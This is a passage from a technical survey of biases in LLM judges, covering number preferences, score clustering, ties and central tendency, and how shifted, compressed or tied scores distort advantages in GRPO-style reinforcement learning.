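Ansari concluded that the base model doesn't predict which number the tuned model will favour. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, give a reason to qualify this. They had two model families complete 15 random choices, such as a dice roll, after 100 different opening phrases. The base models' choices varied widely with the phrase. After training on example replies, the choices were almost the same whatever the phrase and closely matched the base model's choices after one of the phrases. Later training stages mostly concentrated the probability further on the same options. With 100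 phrases to search, a fairly close match is likely by chance. But Ansari used only one prompt format for the base models, so a favourite that seemed new after tuning may already have been the base model's favourite under another wording.

### Subtracting the preference from a judge's scores

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, used random choices to correct a judge. They asked it for a random number on its own scoring scale in ten different wordings, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each score. From this average, P_random, they computed a correction for each score y on a scale with K possible scores:

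B(y) = log(1/K) − log P_random(y)

The correction is negative for a score that the model picks too often and positive for one it picks too rarely. When the model judges an answer, the method adds the correction to each score's logit, the raw value that the model converts into a probability:

corrected p(y) = softmax(logit(y) + λ × B(y))

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. The parameter λ sets the strength of the correction. Asato and colleagues chose λ between 0.1 and 1 using examples with human scores.

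Suppose a judge uses a scale of 1 to 3 and, when asked for a random number, picks 3 with a probability of 0.6. It then reads a mediocre answer. With λ at 1, the correction works like this:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Correction B | +0.51 | +0.51 | −0.59 |
| Judge's probabilities | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

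The correction lowers the weighted score from 2.30 to 1.95 and changes the most likely score from 3 to 2. If the judge assigns another answer a probability of 0.98 for a score of 3 and 0.01 for each of the other scores, the correction lowers that answer's weighted score only from 2.97 to 2.91. The gap between the two answers grows from 0.67 to 0.96. Correcting for a number preference changes the differences between answers as well as the overall level of the scores, because the preference has the most effect when the judge is unsure.

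Asato and colleagues tested five open judges, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on four tasks. In one version of the method, the request for a random number followed the instructions for the judging task. With this version, the average rank correlation with human scores, where 100 is perfect agreement, rose from 61.9 to 71.5 for sentence similarity, from 56.3 to 61.7 for sentence relatedness, and from 34.4 to 38.0 for summary coherence.

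Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one judge. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation rose from 7.45 to 47.0, while the average of the other four, which already agreed well with people, rose only from 75.5 to 77.6. Before the correction, Llama hardly worked as a judge, with a typical error of about three points on a six-value scale of 0 to 5.

### A preference that appears only in grading

The method hardly helped on the fourth task, rating a reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The replies and human scores came from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The average correlation was 13.0 without the correction, 13.8 with the version that included the task instructions and 14.4 with the plain request for a random number.

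Human raters gave 4 more often than any other score, but four of the five judges gave most of the replies a 3. When the same models picked random numbers, they did not favour 3. The method therefore treated 3 as an underused score and raised its probability further. If the invented judge above gave too many 2s when grading, the method would worsen that error too, raising the probability of a 2 from 0.30 to 0.45 based on the judge's random choices.

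Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability, which may well explain the low correlations but not why the judges settled on 3. A simpler explanation is the rubric, which reserves 4 for a reply that addresses the request perfectly and comprehensively, and gives 3 to one that succeeds but could be slightly more comprehensive. Almost any reply could be more comprehensive, so a judge that applies the wording literally will give a lot of 3s.

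An older method, contextual calibration, estimates a judge's preference for certain scores from its response to an empty input such as "N/A". It raised the average correlation on helpfulness to 15.6, perhaps because the judge is given an input to grade. But it also increased the average squared error from 1.75 to 1.87, so it is not a clear improvement.

Results on longer scales are also evidence against random-number habits as the main cause of clustering. Stureborg and colleagues found peaks at 90 and 95 on a scale of 1 to 100, whereas Ansari's tuned models avoided multiples of 10 and most often favoured 42 when picking random numbers. Unlike a random 42, a score of 42 out of 100 marks an answer as poor. Stureborg and colleagues point out that academic grading often ignores the values below 60, as their judges did. Doyun Kim and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini also favoured a round value,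 frequently giving 7.0 on a scale of 6.2 to 7.2.

Judges don't reliably avoid the ends of a scale either. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Qwen3-235B's scores were heavily concentrated near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Ansari tested only smaller Qwen3 models, so the comparison isn't exact, but a general tendency to avoid endpoints clearly didn't stop Qwen3-235B from giving very high scores. It may have accepted the solutions too readily.

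The numbers a model tends to pick when asked for a random one can therefore explain part of the clustering in its scores, mainly when the judge is weak or uncertain. But a judge can also favour some numbers only when it is grading.

### The same judges before and after tuning

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from base and tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B to look for an effect of tuning. The models rated translations in seven language pairs, grammar corrections from three datasets and the difficulty of words in nine languages, all on a scale from 0 to 9. Each model scored every item ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

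They measured clustering with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis is high when most scores are close together and a few are far away. The table shows the results for English-to-German translations and the correlation between the models' scores and human scores.

| Judge | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, tuned | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned |
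|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

In one place the paper also gives Qwen's tuned kurtosis as 21.05, apparently copied from Llama. Either figure is an increase.

The tuned models gave most of these translations a score of about 8. Gemma lost nearly all of its agreement with people, but the other three agreed with people more than their base versions did. Across all seven language pairs, the correlation was higher after tuning in 24 of 28 combinations of model and language pair, and the four exceptions all involved Gemma. A base model's more even spread of scores doesn't necessarily make it a better judge, because it may simply result from not following the instructions well.

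Sato and colleagues conclude that tuning causes the clustering. Their grammar and word-difficulty results support this, since kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations for grammar and in 30 of 36 for word difficulty. For translation, it rose in only 15 of 28, and Qwen's rose for just one of the seven language pairs. Scores for translations from Nepali and Sinhala showed no excessive clustering. The researchers suggest that these languages are rare in the tuning data.

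Kurtosis is also a poor measure of some kinds of clustering. A judge that gave half the answers a 2 and the other half an 8 would have a kurtosis of −2, lower than a bell curve's, even though it used only two scores. Averaging ten scores per text may have made the base models' scores look more evenly spread than they were. If a model draws its scores at random from the same distribution for every text, averaging ten of them divides the kurtosis by ten, so a favourite number could easily disappear from the averages.

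Spreading the scores out again did not reliably make them more accurate. Sato and colleagues reweighted the tuned models' scores to bring them closer to the overall distribution of human scores. For Mistral's German translations, this cut the kurtosis from 52.92 to 3.39, but the correlation fell from 0.198 to 0.147. For Llama, the kurtosis fell from 21.05 to 11.89 and the correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.380. Reweighting helps only if the judge's less likely scores still contain information about quality; otherwise it breaks ties between answers without ranking them any better.

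### Common digits, task wording and the rubric

A model might also favour a digit because it was common in the training text. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted the digits in a large collection of text used to train OLMo-2. Small digits were much more common than large ones, following Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often, and the models still produced too many small digits. For Mistral-7B, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small.

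This could help explain why Qwen2.5-7B favoured 2 as a judge on two of Fujinuma's scales, or why Asato and colleagues' Qwen and Mistral models tended to pick 1 at random. It can't explain scores clustering at 8, because 8 is one of the rarer digits. But the overall counts may be the wrong ones for a judge, because a score of 8 could be rare in the training text as a whole but common in reviews and other ratings, which Shao and colleagues did not count separately.

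The models' preferences also changed considerably when Asato and colleagues put the judging instructions before the request for a random number. Including these instructions corrected the scores better in most cases, which suggests that a model favours different numbers for different tasks. But part of this advantage came from the limit on λ. When the researchers allowed values up to 10, the plain request reached an average correlation of 70.6 on sentence similarity, close to the 71.5 with the task instructions.

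Even without a task, the way a researcher asks for the number can change which one a model favours. Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards the highest number in Asato and colleagues' test, whereas the tuned models in Ansari's test almost never picked it. Ansari started most of the compared replies with "Answer:" and excluded cases where a valid integer had a probability below 10%. Asato and colleagues had no such cutoff, so some of the preferences they measured may come from replies the model would rarely have given.

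The rubric's wording could also explain the many 3s for helpfulness. A judge may reduce a whole scale to a simpler decision. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. On the 15 essays that human examiners also graded, it gave only 3.5 or 7.5, while one examiner's scores ranged from 4 to 10. Haiku's written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so it had evidently read the essays. The study describes its scores as a pass/fail split, with nothing between 4 and 7, the range in which most of these essays fell. Regrading the essays with a reworded rubric would help show whether the two scores depend on the rubric or come from Haiku itself.

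## Scores bunched together and the ties they cause

Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two different scores across 15 Thai bar essays, which is an extreme case of clustering. More often, a judge uses several scores but understates differences in quality, so a clearly better answer gets one more point instead of three, or no more points. When two answers of different quality get the same score, anyone relying on the score has to choose between them at random.

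Such ties are still common. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared 21 ways of scoring research ideas, and judges limited to whole numbers often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs. The benchmark's own reward models, which output decimals, tied on at most about 1%. A low tie rate doesn't show that the scores are accurate, though, because random decimals would almost never tie either.

### Chat answers near the top of the scale

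Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied judges that rate one answer at a time with no reference answer. They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference data, which has a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. Twelve judges, including three trained specifically to judge, scored each answer ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

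On the ten-point scale, the preferred answers mostly scored above 8 and the rejected ones only slightly lower. Two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. A rejected answer can deserve a high score if it was good but paired with a better one, but the scores often failed to separate the two.

Girrbach and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4's preferences. They first counted agreement only when the judge scored the preferred answer strictly higher, then counted ties as agreement too. The difference between the two figures is the tie rate. The table gives percentages of pairs.

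| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4 | 62.2 | 8.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7 | 39.7 | 17.6 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

Averaged over the 12 judges, the tie rate was 53% on the five-point scale and 36% on the ten-point scale. But breaking a tie helps only if the judge favors the better answer, taken here to be the one GPT-4 preferred. With the wider scale, Llama 70B's tie rate fell by 15.4 percentage points, of which 11.1 went to the preferred answer and 4.3 to the rejected one. InternLM's fell by 35.2 points, which split almost evenly, 17.4 to 17.8, so the ties it broke matched GPT-4's preferences no more often than chance.

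The scores were also unstable. Even the steadiest judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time. If two answers are a point apart or less, a one-point change can create a tie or reverse their order.

### What the whole number leaves out

A tie may mean the judge detects no difference between two answers, or one too small to change the digit. The probabilities the judge assigns to each possible digit can help distinguish these cases. On a 1-to-9 scale, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. On those tied pairs, the probability-weighted score was higher for the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

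On a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before. When Wang and colleagues instead rounded the probability-weighted score to the nearest whole number, ties fell from 16% of pairs on the nine-point scale to 3% on the 99-point scale. A wide scale does little to reduce ties if the most likely score is always one of the same few numbers. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains mathematically how taking the most likely score loses information.

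Girrbach and colleagues tested how much of the lost information helps with a harder task. They collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and had GPT-5-mini rank them as a reference. The table shows the rank correlation with that reference for three ways of scoring. The last uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on preferred and rejected answers to predict quality from the judge's internal activations.

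| Judge | Whole number, 1–10 | Probability-weighted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.25 | | 0.36 |

The probabilities improved the ranking for three of the judges but made Qwen3-14B's worse than random. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, couldn't follow the prompt to output only a number. That prompt differed from the one for whole-number scores, so the change of prompt may account for some of the differences.

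The probe's results are harder to interpret because a probe learns from labelled examples and may have learned to recognise good answers from features that the judge never used for its scores. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without preference labels, to tell the answers of strong models from those of weak ones. These did better than whole-number scores for Prometheus (0.38) but worse for Phi-4 (0.33) and Qwen3-14B (0.37). The activations evidently contain information about quality, but only the probabilities directly show the judge's tendency towards a different score.

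Ties also occur when judges score agents. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary judge tied on 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one task, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs, while the other never checked them on the real database. The written reasoning of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned the missing check but described the difference in hedged terms such as "slightly cleaner". Using the probabilities of 20 possible scores instead of one raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5% on a sample of 200 agent runs.

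### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

Judges can also show central tendency, using the ends of a scale too rarely. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, looked for this bias in a screening test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing 11:10, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet 597 drawings from a survey of older Americans, about 100 for each score. They also trained image models on other drawings from the survey.

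GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, compared with 91% for the best trained model. This measure hides frequent one-point errors at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 that humans scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4 and only 22 a score of 5.

Errors at the end of a scale can only go towards the middle, so any imperfect judge would make some errors in that direction. The trained model faces the same limit, and it erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. But the trained model had also learned how this survey's human scorers used the scale, which the language models had no chance to do.

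Zhang and colleagues believe that GPT-5 can use extreme scores but avoids them, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4. The same figures also support another explanation, that GPT-5 could hardly tell true 4s from true 5s. It gave a 5 to only 22 true 5s, whereas a judge that recognised the best drawings but was reluctant to give a 5 would still give that score more often to true 5s than to true 4s. GPT-5 could tell 0s from 1s, since it gave a 0 to about a third of the true 0s but to only two of the true 1s, so at the bottom of the scale the problem was where it set the boundary.

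Giving GPT-5 thirty scored example drawings, five for each score, helped mainly with drawings that deserved the highest score. The share of true 5s it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, while the share of true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also tested whether medical language in the prompt made the model cautious. When they removed that language, GPT-5 scored only 5% of the true 5s correctly, and its average error grew from 0.67 to 0.82 points. The medical language therefore doesn't explain the pattern, which also appeared in 386 drawings from Thailand.

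### Essays and the slope of a judge's scores

Compression can affect the whole scale as well as its ends. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured it on 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two versions of Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities over the permitted answers instead of writing text.

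The slope is how many levels a judge's score rises, on average, when the human score rises by one. A slope of 1 means the judge's scores rise as much as the human scores, and a slope of 0 means they don't rise at all. Across all six traits, the judges' slopes ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared one human rater with the other in the same way, the slope was 0.50.

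This doesn't mean that the human raters compressed their scores by half. An essay with a high score from one rater is often an essay that this rater happened to overrate, so the other rater's score tends to be lower. Suppose that neither rater compresses anything and that their errors are unrelated. The slope of one rater's scores against the other's is then

slope = quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

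A slope of 0.50 means that the two variances are equal. But the judges' scores were compared with the average of both raters, which has half the error variance, so a judge that did not compress its scores would have a slope of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, ignoring rounding. Relative to that slope, the judges' scores rose by roughly 0.43 to 0.66 levels for each level of quality. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that the 0.50 figure understates the compression.

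The judges' essay scores gathered toward the low end of the scale. The human raters put 25.4% of their scores at levels 4 and 5, but none of the five judges put more than 4.2% there. Gemini scored the weakest third or so of the essays 0.59 levels too low and the best ones 1.09 levels too low. Raising every score from Jev's main version by one level increased its share of exact matches from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% between the two human raters. Such a shift can correct scores that are too low overall, but it doesn't change the difference in error between weak and strong essays, except where scores reach the end of the scale.

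The judges may have lacked a standard that the raters had learned. The rubric describes level 3 in grammar as "Some errors in grammar and usage", and a rater trained on learners' essays may tolerate many more errors than that suggests. Two sets of dialogues provide further evidence. Both used the same three-level description of an engaging reply, but the judges scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low in one set and at most 0.31 too low in the other. People had given the top level in 59.4% of ratings in the first set and 34.7% in the second. The raters apparently judged each reply by a standard specific to its set, which the written description did not mention.

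### When a cautious score is the best estimate

A judge that avoids extreme scores may be making good use of uncertain evidence. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1, and the judge's reading of any answer has an error variance of 1. The judge reads an answer as a 5. Answers that good are rare, so it is more likely that the judge has overrated a somewhat weaker one. The best estimate moves the reading towards the mean:

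estimate = mean + (quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)) × (reading − mean)

Here that gives 3 + ½ × (5 − 3) = 4. The same rule set the rational weight of an earlier score, but here the average answer takes the place of that score. The rule minimises the average squared error and, before rounding, keeps the answers in the same order.

This caution produces more ties when scores are rounded. If the judge rounds its readings directly to a scale of 1 to 5, two randomly chosen answers tie about 21% of the time. If it first moves each reading halfway to the mean, they tie about 37% of the time, because every reading between 2 and 4 becomes a 3. The cautious estimates are more accurate on average, but they distinguish similar answers less well.

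Rational caution depends on how uncertain the judge is, which distinguishes it from habit. With an error variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the best estimate for a reading of 5 is about 4.8. A judge that avoids a 5 from habit will still give a 4 when the evidence is clear. The answers that a rational judge scores 4 should average 4 in quality, whereas those that a habitually cautious judge scores 4 will average higher.

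By this standard, the essay judges' low slopes are not evidence of habit. If a judge's scores were the best possible predictions of the human scores, their slope would equal the square of the correlation between the two. Jev's main version had an average correlation of 0.48, which gives a slope of 0.23, but its slopes on the six traits averaged 0.34. This calculation is rough because it uses a rank correlation, but it suggests that Jev's scores varied too much for their accuracy rather than too little. The scores were also more than a level too low on average, which caution can't explain.

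The clock drawings are harder to assess. The benchmark contained about as many 0s as any other score, but in the survey, fewer than 1% of the drawings set aside for testing had a 0. A judge that assumed a realistic mix of scores would have good reason to be cautious about scoring a drawing as unrecognisable. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that human feedback during training taught models to avoid extreme scores, but they did not test this. Asking the judge for its confidence in each score would help tell the two explanations apart, because rational caution should be weakest where confidence is highest.

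### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. If several answers share the highest score, the choice between them is random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives an example in which four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A good judge picks the first, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the answer chosen has an average quality of about 0.74.

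The paper tested GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. In the reference scores that came with the data, only 16.1% did. To measure the cost, the paper calculated how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

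GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, when guessing would succeed for about 25%.

### Agreement across prompts and within one

The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would consider usable. It hid the poor choices because it covered all prompts together. In this invented example, a judge scores three answers to an easy prompt and three to a hard one:

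| | Easy 1 | Easy 2 | Easy 3 | Hard 1 | Hard 2 | Hard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge's score | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The overall correlation is 0.92, yet the judge gives the best answer to each prompt the lowest score.

Real data can have the same structure. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered their correlation from 0.47 to 0.27. Easy comparisons can also hide the weakness. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four.

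The problem was less severe for a stronger judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and it recovered 69.4% of the possible improvement. Llama-3.3-70B had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23, and it recovered 18.6%. All five judges in this comparison had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

Girrbach and colleagues found that probability-weighted scores hardly mattered on benchmarks that correlate scores for single answers with human or GPT-4 ratings. Llama-3.3-70B's average correlation was 0.60 with weighted scores and 0.61 with whole numbers. But when the model ranked 22 answers to the same prompt, weighting raised its correlation from 0.30 to 0.45. The reason may be that small differences in score can decide the order of similar answers but matter little when answers vary widely in quality.

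### Breaking ties with more scores or direct comparisons

Having the judge score each answer several times and adding up the scores can break ties. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, and gives a better answer the same scores with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows how often the two answers are ranked correctly with one score each and with the sum of eight scores each.

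| | Better answer higher | Tie | Better answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| Sum of eight | 76% | 15% | 8% |

The sum serves the same purpose as the probability-weighted score but doesn't require access to the probabilities. It works only if the repeated scores vary, and it can't correct an error that every score shares.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sum repeated scores from DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes new criteria and a critique each time before it scores answers from 1 to 10. The sum of eight scores can take 73 different values, and the sum of 32 can take 289. Across several benchmarks, the judge's average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sample to 70.6% with eight, but only to 71.0% with 32, even though the number of possible values kept growing. An ordinary judge built on the same base model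 improved only from 67.0% to 67.6% with eight samples, perhaps because its repeated judgments were too similar.

Fewer ties don't guarantee much better choices. On 500 of the best-of-N prompts, the top score was tied for 99% of prompts when GPT-5 scored each answer once, and for 29% when the researcher averaged five scores per answer. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the new differences between answers must have been noise or too small to identify the best one.

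Direct comparison helped more with pairs of answers. When GPT-5 saw both answers at once, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs that were tied under separate scoring but not in the reference, it nearly always chose a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from differences that the judge misses when it reads the answers separately, rather than from information hidden by the tied scores.

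The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible improvement when it scored each answer separately, but only 12.3% when it compared all six pairs and the researcher combined the results. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons in a smaller test of 40 prompts.

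## What shifted, compressed and tied scores do to learning

To choose the best of several answers, a judge only has to score the right one highest. Training also depends on the distances between scores, which determine how strongly the update reinforces each answer. Some distortions of these distances cancel out when the training code computes advantages, but others change what the policy learns even if the judge ranks every answer correctly. A few invented groups of scores can show which distortions do harm.

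### What cancels within a group

Suppose something multiplies every score in a GRPO group by a positive number a and then adds b. The group's mean changes in the same way and its standard deviation changes by the factor a, so both distortions disappear from the advantages:

(a × rᵢ + b − (a × mean + b)) / (a × std) = (rᵢ − mean) / std

The four summaries in the first GRPO example scored 4.1, 3.6, 3.2 and 3.1. If an anchor lowers all four scores by 0.4, the advantages stay the same. They also stay the same if the judge mixes in an earlier score of 2.0 with a weight of one quarter, which turns the scores into 3.575, 3.2, 2.9 and 2.825. So neither an anchor shared by the whole group nor a judge that shrinks every difference in quality by the same proportion does any harm here.

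This no longer holds when the scores are rounded. The original scores round to 4, 4, 3 and 3, which gives the first two summaries advantages of +1. With either anchor, the rounded scores are 4, 3, 3 and 3. The second summary's advantage is now −0.58, so the update makes it less likely instead of more likely. Scores can also tie at the end of the scale. If the highest score is 5 and an anchor adds a point, answers that deserve 4.2 and 4.8 both get a 5.

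The cancellation also requires the training code to compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that reinforcement learning code typically normalises advantages across a whole batch of prompts. A low earlier score attached to one prompt can then push all of that prompt's answers below the batch average. This push doesn't depend on the answers' content, so it has no consistent direction over many samples, but it makes each update noisier.

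### An anchor on half the answers

If eight equally good answers would all score 4.0, but four are shown to the judge with an earlier score that lowers the new one by 0.4, those four score 3.6. That is roughly GPT-4.1's average shift in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. The mean is then 3.8 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the update treats the four answers without the anchor as clearly good, with advantages of +1, and the four with it as clearly bad, with advantages of −1.

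A much weaker anchor would do the same. If it lowered the scores by only 0.04, the standard deviation would be 0.02 and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out, when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on the share of answers that receive each value. For eight equally good answers, they are:

| Answers with the anchor | Advantage without the anchor | Advantage with the anchor |
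|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If anchors affect answers at random, their effects average out over many groups, but they still obscure real differences between answers. Suppose four answers deserve 4.2 and four deserve 4.0, and the anchor lowers the scores of two answers of each kind by 0.4. The better answers would all have had an advantage of +1 without the anchor. Now two of them have +1.34 and the other two have −0.45, while two of the weaker answers have +0.45. The better answers' average advantage falls from 1 to 0.45.

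Averaging doesn't help if the anchor correlates with something the policy controls. In a revision loop, a poor first draft gets a low score, which can pull down the score of the revision. The policy can then learn to avoid whatever its revisions have in common, including the habits that made them good.

### Ties and one stray point

Ties remove information differently. Suppose the true qualities of eight answers are evenly spaced from 0.50 to 0.85, and a judge gives the worst a 7, the best a 9 and the other six an 8.

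| Quality | Advantage from quality | Judge's score | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.53 | 7 | −2 |
| 0.55 | −1.09 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.65 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.65 | −0.22 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.22 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.09 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1.53 | 9 | 2 |

The policy learns nothing from six of the eight answers, although the second best is much better than the second worst. It learns more strongly from the other two. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator, the squared advantages in a group add up to the number of answers, so the squares in both columns total 8. Ties therefore concentrate the update on fewer answers without making it smaller overall, unless all the scores are equal, in which case there is no update.

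Dividing by the group's standard deviation is risky when the judge's scores are noisy. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but seven get an 8 and one gets a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the answer with the 9 has an advantage of about 2.65 and the others have about −0.38. An advantage of 2.65 is the highest possible in a group of eight, and an outstanding answer would get the same value if the other seven were mediocre and had tied scores.

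Such accidents could dominate training with a judge that gives nearly every answer an 8. If each answer has a 2% chance of a stray 9, all the scores are equal in 85% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. In almost all of the other 15%, one answer gets the largest possible advantage by luck. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples new ones, so with this judge it would train only on groups with stray scores.

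### Leaving out the division

The stray 9 gets such a large advantage because GRPO divides by a small standard deviation. Some methods, such as Dr. GRPO and RLOO, only subtract a baseline. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO to stop very easy and very hard questions from getting extra weight. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others, and Bay and Yearick prove that its advantages equal Dr. GRPO's apart from a constant factor.

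*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used RLOO to train research agents that search the web and examine images. In its example, two attempts that score 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50. If the scores differ by only 0.02, the advantages are +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases.

Without the division, the advantages in the group with the stray 9 are 0.875 for the 9 and −0.125 for each 8. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division makes advantages nearly three times smaller when one of eight binary rewards differs from the rest, and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. A higher learning rate could make up for a uniform reduction, but the more important effect is that a group with one stray point now counts for less than a group whose scores range from 3 to 9.

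*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the exaggerated advantages "illusory" and attributes failures in training image generators to them. The experiments used trained reward models, which often gave similar images nearly identical scores. With one model, scores rose throughout training while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, and another model encouraged oversaturated colours. Random noise would not push every image in the same direction, so these models must also have had small but consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues accept that smaller updates would only slow the drift, because the policy would still be learning from the wrong score differences.

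Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each one's win rate as its reward. They credit part of the benefit to the wider spread of win rates, but the spread alone can't explain it, because GRPO's division removes any change of scale. A perfect ranking of eight images gives evenly spaced win rates, with the same advantages of −1.53 to 1.53 as in the table above, and so does an arbitrary ranking of eight identical images. The benefit has to come from more accurate comparisons or from the fact that a strict ranking never gives one image an advantage of 2.65.

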